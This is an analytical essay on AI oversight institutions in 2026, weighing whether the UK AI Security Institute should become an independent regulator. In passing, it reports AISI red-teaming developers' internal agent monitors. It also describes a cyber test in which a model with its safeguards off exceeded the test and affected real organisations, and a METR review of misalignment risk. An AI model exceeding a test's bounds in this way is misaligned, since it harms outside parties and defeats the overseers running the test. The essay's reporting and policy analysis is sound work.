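On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Loss of control had been one of the institute's original subjects, and it remained on the agenda after the institute was renamed.

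Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also called for an international agreement that humans must always retain control of AI, and promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Few regulators can get a prime minister to repeat their warning within a day, and defenders of placing AISI at the centre of government can fairly cite this as a benefit.

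But the letter is a poor test of independence, because it supported what Burnham already wanted to say. Weeks earlier, he had promised at his party conference to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. He also asked AISI to publish the letter, so the decision to make it public was at least partly his. If the directors had instead written that the Cabinet Office was giving AI agents to civil servants too quickly, and that letter had also appeared the next day, it would be much better evidence that AISI can speak freely.

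AISI has been slower to respond to Parliament. The Commons business committee asked in July 2026 to meet the institute. In a letter to AISI's director on 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. The committee's chair called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

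Nothing in the letter suggests that a minister blocked the meeting. The request came in the month the government abolished AISI's department, which could easily explain a lost email or a nervous official. The committee also formally examines the business department, which AISI has never been part of, so it may have been unclear who should answer.

AISI's director gave evidence on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the other witnesses on the panel as the Cabinet Office's most senior official and the business department's director general for science, innovation and growth. MPs could question all three, but AISI's director had to answer beside officials responsible for adoption and growth. A private session with only the testers might have drawn out disagreements that civil servants would not volunteer in front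 of a superior.

### The law that has not arrived

*Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026) reports that ministers have been promising a law on the most powerful AI models since 2024 but had not introduced a bill by late September 2026. The government has also promised to put AISI on a legal footing, but has not introduced a bill to do so. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister described the economic benefits of AI and the role of existing regulators but did not answer the question (Parallel Parliament).

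Ministers' later statements on legislation are mixed. In a speech on 12 October 2026, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but argued that institutions with deep expertise mattered too, and praised AISI's more than one hundred technical experts. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan had refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" at the Labour conference shortly before. He argued there that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and copyright law made it illegal to train an advanced language model. Breese quotes a lawyer saying this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without permission, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. Narayan's argument also applies only to models built in Britain, while AISI mostly tests models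 built abroad.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). He argued that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, because American and Chinese companies make them (Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026)). Whether or not developers would withhold their models, his opposition shows the limits of moving AISI. Its testers no longer share a department with most of the government's business support, but the minister responsible for business can still publicly oppose a law that would make their tests compulsory.

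A week after the prime minister published AISI's warning, the government was using it to seek an international agreement while resisting a domestic law. Those positions are compatible, because a country can reasonably want others to accept the same rules first. They also suit a government that wants to be seen acting on safety without putting investment at risk.

### What "Guardrails for growth" asks for

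In its report on AI safety, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI but emphasised that the institute "is not a regulator". As long as cooperation is voluntary, AISI has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release or hear about a dangerous incident, and nothing has to happen when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

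The committee lists ten gaps, the second of which is the lack of a legal right to examine models. Others include the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The committee would address these gaps with a combination of measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

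It also calls on the government to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation and talented staff that AISI has relied on. These aims could conflict with the new powers. If the law lets AISI demand a model, a developer may hand over only what the law requires and stop volunteering anything more.

The committee's title reflects its view that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. The committee also hopes that Britain will sell AI testing abroad. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that AISI help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and advise the government on what to buy from them. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit. The change would also give AISI a promotional task, and an institute that had spent years building up British testing firms might be slow to report that one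 of them had missed a dangerous flaw. They advise against having AISI lead the public sector's use of AI, because that would overstretch its technical staff. The conflict of interest between promoting AI and judging its safety is another good reason against it.

### AISI as the regulator or as its adviser

If Parliament passes a law, it could make AISI the regulator, as ControlAI has proposed, or create a regulator that relies on AISI's tests.

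Making AISI the regulator would give the power to act to the body that already has the knowledge, and no second body would have to compete with it for testers. It would also close the clearest gap the committee found in the present system. Today, if AISI concludes that a model can break into hospital networks and the developer disagrees, the developer may release it anyway.

However, enforcement would change how developers treat AISI. An engineer who now describes a strange test result over the phone might first have to ask a lawyer whether the company could be fined for it. Suppose developers tell AISI about 20 serious flaws a year and fix 15 of them on its advice. If AISI could punish them, they might disclose only 10, and it could make them fix all 10. AISI would then have to find at least five of the undisclosed flaws through its own inspections to match the original 15 fixes. Comparing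 only the number of fixes could be misleading, though, because the five flaws that developers refuse to fix voluntarily are probably the most expensive to fix, and some may be the most dangerous.

Becoming a regulator would also change AISI's work. A regulator has to give developers a hearing, write down its reasons and defend them in court, and some researchers who joined AISI to study models would not want to do that. AISI would also have to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, although its founding paper warned that tests might not reveal everything a model can do. After approving a model, it might be reluctant to publish research showing that its tests had missed something.

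With a separate regulator, AISI's researchers could keep studying models while other officials decided what to do about the results. Competition and banking cases separate investigators from decision-makers in a similar way. A separate regulator alone would not make oversight independent, because ministers could still influence it by controlling its evidence if AISI stayed in the Cabinet Office. They could delay a report or soften its summary, and the regulator might never know. Ireland's 13 authorities face the same risk with their shared experts.

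The two bodies would also need a rule on sharing confidential information. If AISI shared everything with the regulator, developers would treat AISI as the regulator. If it shared nothing, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. A workable compromise would let AISI keep ordinary research discussions private but require it to report any serious danger.

A separate regulator with its own right to commission AISI's tests and see the raw results looks like the better design, provided the government will pay for both bodies. If it will not, giving AISI limited powers to examine models and demand incident reports would be better than waiting. Parliament could then leave the decision to block a release to a minister, who would have to publish AISI's advice. This would fit the committee's view that elected politicians should decide which risks to accept.

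Under either design, AISI would need protections that no choice of department would provide. A statute could give its director a fixed term, bar ministers from giving instructions about individual tests, and require AISI to publish its results by a deadline unless it gave security reasons for withholding them. Parliament would also have to secure AISI's budget, because the government's 2023 promise of steady funding was conditional and lasts only until the end of the decade.

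## Whether distance from government costs access, expertise and influence

Some opponents of an independent AI regulator would object to it however well its statute was written. They think developers show unreleased models to testers because those testers are close to ministers and cannot punish anyone. On this view, an independent regulator with the power to fine would see fewer models, attract weaker staff and have no influence in government.

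AISI is close to ministers and has no power to punish, so its success can't show which of the two matters. Comparing it with bodies that have only one of these features helps to separate them. The events of 2026 also help, because developers and the US government granted and withdrew access to the most capable models several times within a few months.

### What AISI has tested

AISI has no legal right to see a model, so it has tested models before release only when their developers agreed. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year and that the participating companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of the 16 may already have been public, since AISI also tested public models. AISI endorsed none of them and withheld some results because they contained sensitive material. Both practices make it easier for developers to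 cooperate.

The access later extended beyond the models. By July 2026, AISI was attacking the monitors that developers use internally to catch misbehaving AI agents.

The most sensitive condition of access is whether testers get a model without its safeguards. If the public version refuses to attack a computer network, testers can't tell from it what the model would do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI tested Mythos 5, the company's most capable model for hacking at the time, with its cyber safeguards off. AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its normal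 practice then but no longer is.

AISI published a report on this incident on 4 August, although it embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic. The two published further investigations on the same day in October, so the report did not end their cooperation. But the incident gives developers a legitimate reason to ask how secure a tester is before handing over a dangerous model. An independent regulator would have to build equally secure facilities or share AISI's.

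On 1 December 2026 AISI reported tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, again with safeguards off. Both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, though no defenders were active and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. OpenAI had allowed a test that produced an alarming result, but AISI said the result supported OpenAI's own decision to rate both models' hacking ability as "Critical".

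### The American request in September 2026

AISI lost some of its access in September. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, an updated version of the hacking model. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

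The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a US official explained the request by saying "they're American companies". The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models.

American policy is a better explanation than that Anthropic was retaliating for the August incident report, although the timing fits retaliation. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations and that it was working with the US government to add foreign ones. The White House made the same request of OpenAI.

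The administration reversed its decision in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. They seem to count from Politico's report, which would leave out the earlier exclusion from Mythos 5.1.

AISI lost access even though it was close to British ministers and could not fine anyone. Burnham met President Trump in New York on the day of the September launches, and Politico's report came two days later. British ministers may have helped to reverse the decision, which would be a benefit of closeness, but they could lobby Washington just as hard on behalf of an independent regulator.

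A tester that loses early access to closed models can still test open-weight models without a developer's permission, because anyone can download them. AISI found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them. A regulator that no developer trusted could therefore still learn roughly what the best closed models could do, about half a year late. It would miss the chance to have flaws fixed before a closed model's release, and it would learn little about how well the model's safeguards worked.

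### The US centre and the White House

The American counterpart of AISI has always been part of the Commerce Department, which promotes industry. In 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That year, it and AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing.

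In 2026 the White House gave security agencies much of the authority over testing. Under an executive order of 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, helps set a classified standard for the hacking abilities of AI models and decides which models meet it. The government asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before the models are released to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Developers submit models voluntarily, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes.

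CAISI also lost much of its freedom to publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about these reports on 26 June (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

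In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. A government that wanted to promote American AI would have no reason to suppress that result. One report is too little to show that officials choose what CAISI publishes in order to promote American AI, and AISI may have made the decision to publish this one. But an assessment critical of an American model would be a better test of CAISI's freedom to publish.

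CAISI's history fits poorly with the claim that closeness to government brings benefits. Its closeness did not secure it the leading role in the new testing system, and it left the centre less free to speak publicly. American officials as a group kept early access to models, but this was because of their authority over American companies.

### Anthropic's Mythos models and the EU

The EU had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos before it had the power to demand it. By June 2026 Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports the department that contains the AI Office. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen told the European Parliament developers would have to provide access, where necessary, once the Office's powers took effect in August.

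On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled both models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that the order cut off ENISA's access, while some early testers, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version. By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

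From 2 August, the AI Office could demand access and, through the Commission, fine a company that refused. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

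ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners received it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations for access took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The episode doesn't show that compulsion works better than goodwill. Access came less than six weeks after the new powers took effect, and a developer that might soon face a fine has a reason to please the EU. But Anthropic had made its offer before August, and the powers belong to the Commission, not ENISA. The US order probably explains much of the delay, and the US government had presumably relaxed it by September. The prospect of compulsory powers did not, however, make Anthropic withdraw its offer.

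A harder case would arise if the AI Office demanded a model that the US government had forbidden its developer to export. The maximum EU fine is 3 per cent of worldwide sales, or $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. The company's managers would probably accept the fine, because breaking American export controls can lead to prison. European courts might also hesitate to punish a company for obeying its own government.

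### Evaluators outside government

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, is further from ministers than any regulator would be. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

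In November OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works inside the company within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has already used its freedom to criticise. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, it published a review of the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, partly because of examples withheld from the public version. Even if a company cannot veto a reviewer's conclusion, it may be able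 to keep readers from seeing the evidence for it.

These agreements are strong evidence that a tester can get access without being close to ministers, but much weaker evidence that a regulator could, because the companies chose the evaluators and can presumably end the arrangements. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Those examiners have inside access and work for agencies that can punish the bank, but the bank, unlike the AI companies, has to let them in.

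| Body | Basis of its access | What it has obtained | Who can limit access or publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary | Unreleased models, and some models without safeguards | Developers and, in September 2026, the White House |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Unreleased models | Developers; the White House controls its publications |
| NSA and other US security agencies | Voluntary, for models the NSA designates | A request for up to 30 days before release to partners | Developers may refuse; the standard is classified |
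| EU AI Office | Compulsory since August 2026 | Answers to formal requests | US export controls could conflict with a demand |
| ENISA | Negotiated | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Developers and the US government |
| METR | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Work inside the companies | The companies, through redactions and, at OpenAI, requests for delay |

### Staff and pay

AISI has recruited well despite paying less than private firms. Its technical team grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than a hundred experts in October 2026, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among AISI's main successes. Researchers may accept lower pay to test models that few people outside the companies have seen, or to work for the public, and neither reason depends on which minister runs the institute.

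Other bodies inside departments that promote AI have found it harder to keep leaders. CAISI and the EU AI Office's safety unit have both lacked a permanent head. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people days before its powers took effect. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. These vacancies may have had other causes, such as slow hiring rules and political disputes, but they show that being inside a department does not guarantee expertise.

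An independent regulator may be able to pay more than the civil service. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority sets its own salaries outside the civil service scale and gets its money from the firms it regulates. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission also have their own pay systems.

An agency's freedom to set pay does not always depend on its independence, though. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, is part of the Treasury but sets its own pay and is funded by bank fees. EU agencies generally follow the same staff rules as the Commission, although the European Central Bank has its own. If Bruegel's proposed agency followed the Commission's staff rules, it would be independent of the Commission but unable to offer engineers much more money.

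Higher pay would narrow a regulator's salary gap with developers but not close it. Suppose an engineer could earn £400,000 at a developer, £120,000 in a ministry and £200,000 at a regulator that sets its own pay. The regulator would close £80,000 of the £280,000 gap, less than a third. It would still need to offer interesting work to attract engineers, so poor access to models would eventually damage recruitment. If many testers left because they had nothing new to test, developers would have even less reason to trust the regulator with their models.

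The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the UK government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills. This is a reason to build any regulator around AISI's existing staff instead of hiring a second team.

### Decisions that changed

AISI has influenced developers most clearly on small decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which gave developers a chance to fix them. That figure doesn't show how many were fixed, and fixing a flaw demands much less of a company than cancelling a launch.

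The largest change in a developer's plans in 2026 followed an order. Anthropic disabled two of its best models within four days of Lutnick's letter. Three months later, two companies kept new models from AISI after a request that was not legally binding, but both knew what the government had done in June. Developers may therefore take a body's advice more seriously if it can punish them, even when it does not intend to enforce that advice.

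AISI's November letter to the prime minister is still the best example of closeness to government helping a safety body. Burnham quoted its warning, but that doesn't show that the warning changed any decision.

An independent regulator could order a developer to fix a flaw, so it would need ministers less often than AISI does. It would still depend on them for new laws and for help with foreign governments, and its distance from them could make both harder to get. Parliament could reduce this difficulty by requiring ministers to respond publicly to the regulator's formal advice within, say, 30 days.

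An institute can also influence others through its technical work, without being close to government or having legal power. Several other national institutes, including the one in the United States, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, and so do independent evaluators. An institute that moved out of government could keep that influence as long as it had money to maintain the software.

### Four causes that are easy to confuse

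Developers give METR access despite its distance from ministers, so distance alone does not put them off. AISI's experience in September shows that being close to ministers does not protect access when a more powerful government objects.

**Legal powers** could still make developers more guarded, as they might be if AISI became a regulator. Aviation offers a partial remedy. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential safety reports for the American aviation regulator. Pilots who promptly report accidentally breaking a rule usually avoid a penalty, though not if they caused an accident or committed a crime. An AI regulator could likewise let AISI collect confidential reports and waive fines for flaws that developers disclosed quickly.

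AISI's leaders did not expect a stronger legal position to drive developers away. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that a statutory footing would give developers long-term clarity about working with the institute and help give it the "power and independence" it needed. This is only modest evidence because they were explaining government policy, but they knew the developers well.

**Security clearance.** Testers need clearance to use secret intelligence about attackers or to see the classified American standard. A government can clear the staff of an independent body as well as its own officials. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres such as MITRE, which the US government funds but does not run directly, check the standards for AI models. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The security agencies would keep the final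 decision. However, the centres would not be independent of government, because the Defense Department, a large buyer of AI, would choose them.

**The home market.** A government has more control over companies based in its country and more bargaining power over foreign companies that sell a lot there. Suppose letting a regulator test its model would cost a developer £100 million in security work and delays. If refusing could lose it a year's EU profit of £2 billion, the developer would cooperate once it thought the chance of that loss was above 5 per cent. In a country where its yearly profit was £400 million, the chance would have to exceed 25 per cent. The business committee notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Ministers who fear that a British testing law would make developers stay away are therefore worried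 mainly about the size of the British market, and keeping the regulator inside a ministry would not enlarge it.

Governments have tried only some combinations of these features:

| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Close to ministers, no legal powers, most developers abroad | AISI |
| Close to ministers, no regulatory powers, leading developers at home | CAISI |
| Close to ministers, legal powers, leading developers at home | China's internet regulator, which has required security assessments before the release of many public chatbots since 2023 |
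| Inside a promoting department, legal powers, large market but most developers abroad | EU AI Office |
| Outside government, no legal powers, leading developers at home | METR |
| Independent of ministers, with power to demand unreleased advanced models | None of these bodies |

Opponents predict the drawbacks of the last combination most confidently. Bank supervision suggests that an independent body can keep inside access when the law guarantees it. However, an AI developer can release a model in one country and withhold it from another, while banks cannot easily move their customers' business to a country with no supervisor. The United States would be the best place to try such a regulator, because most of the leading developers outside China are there, but since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer securely protect the heads of an enforcement agency from dismissal.
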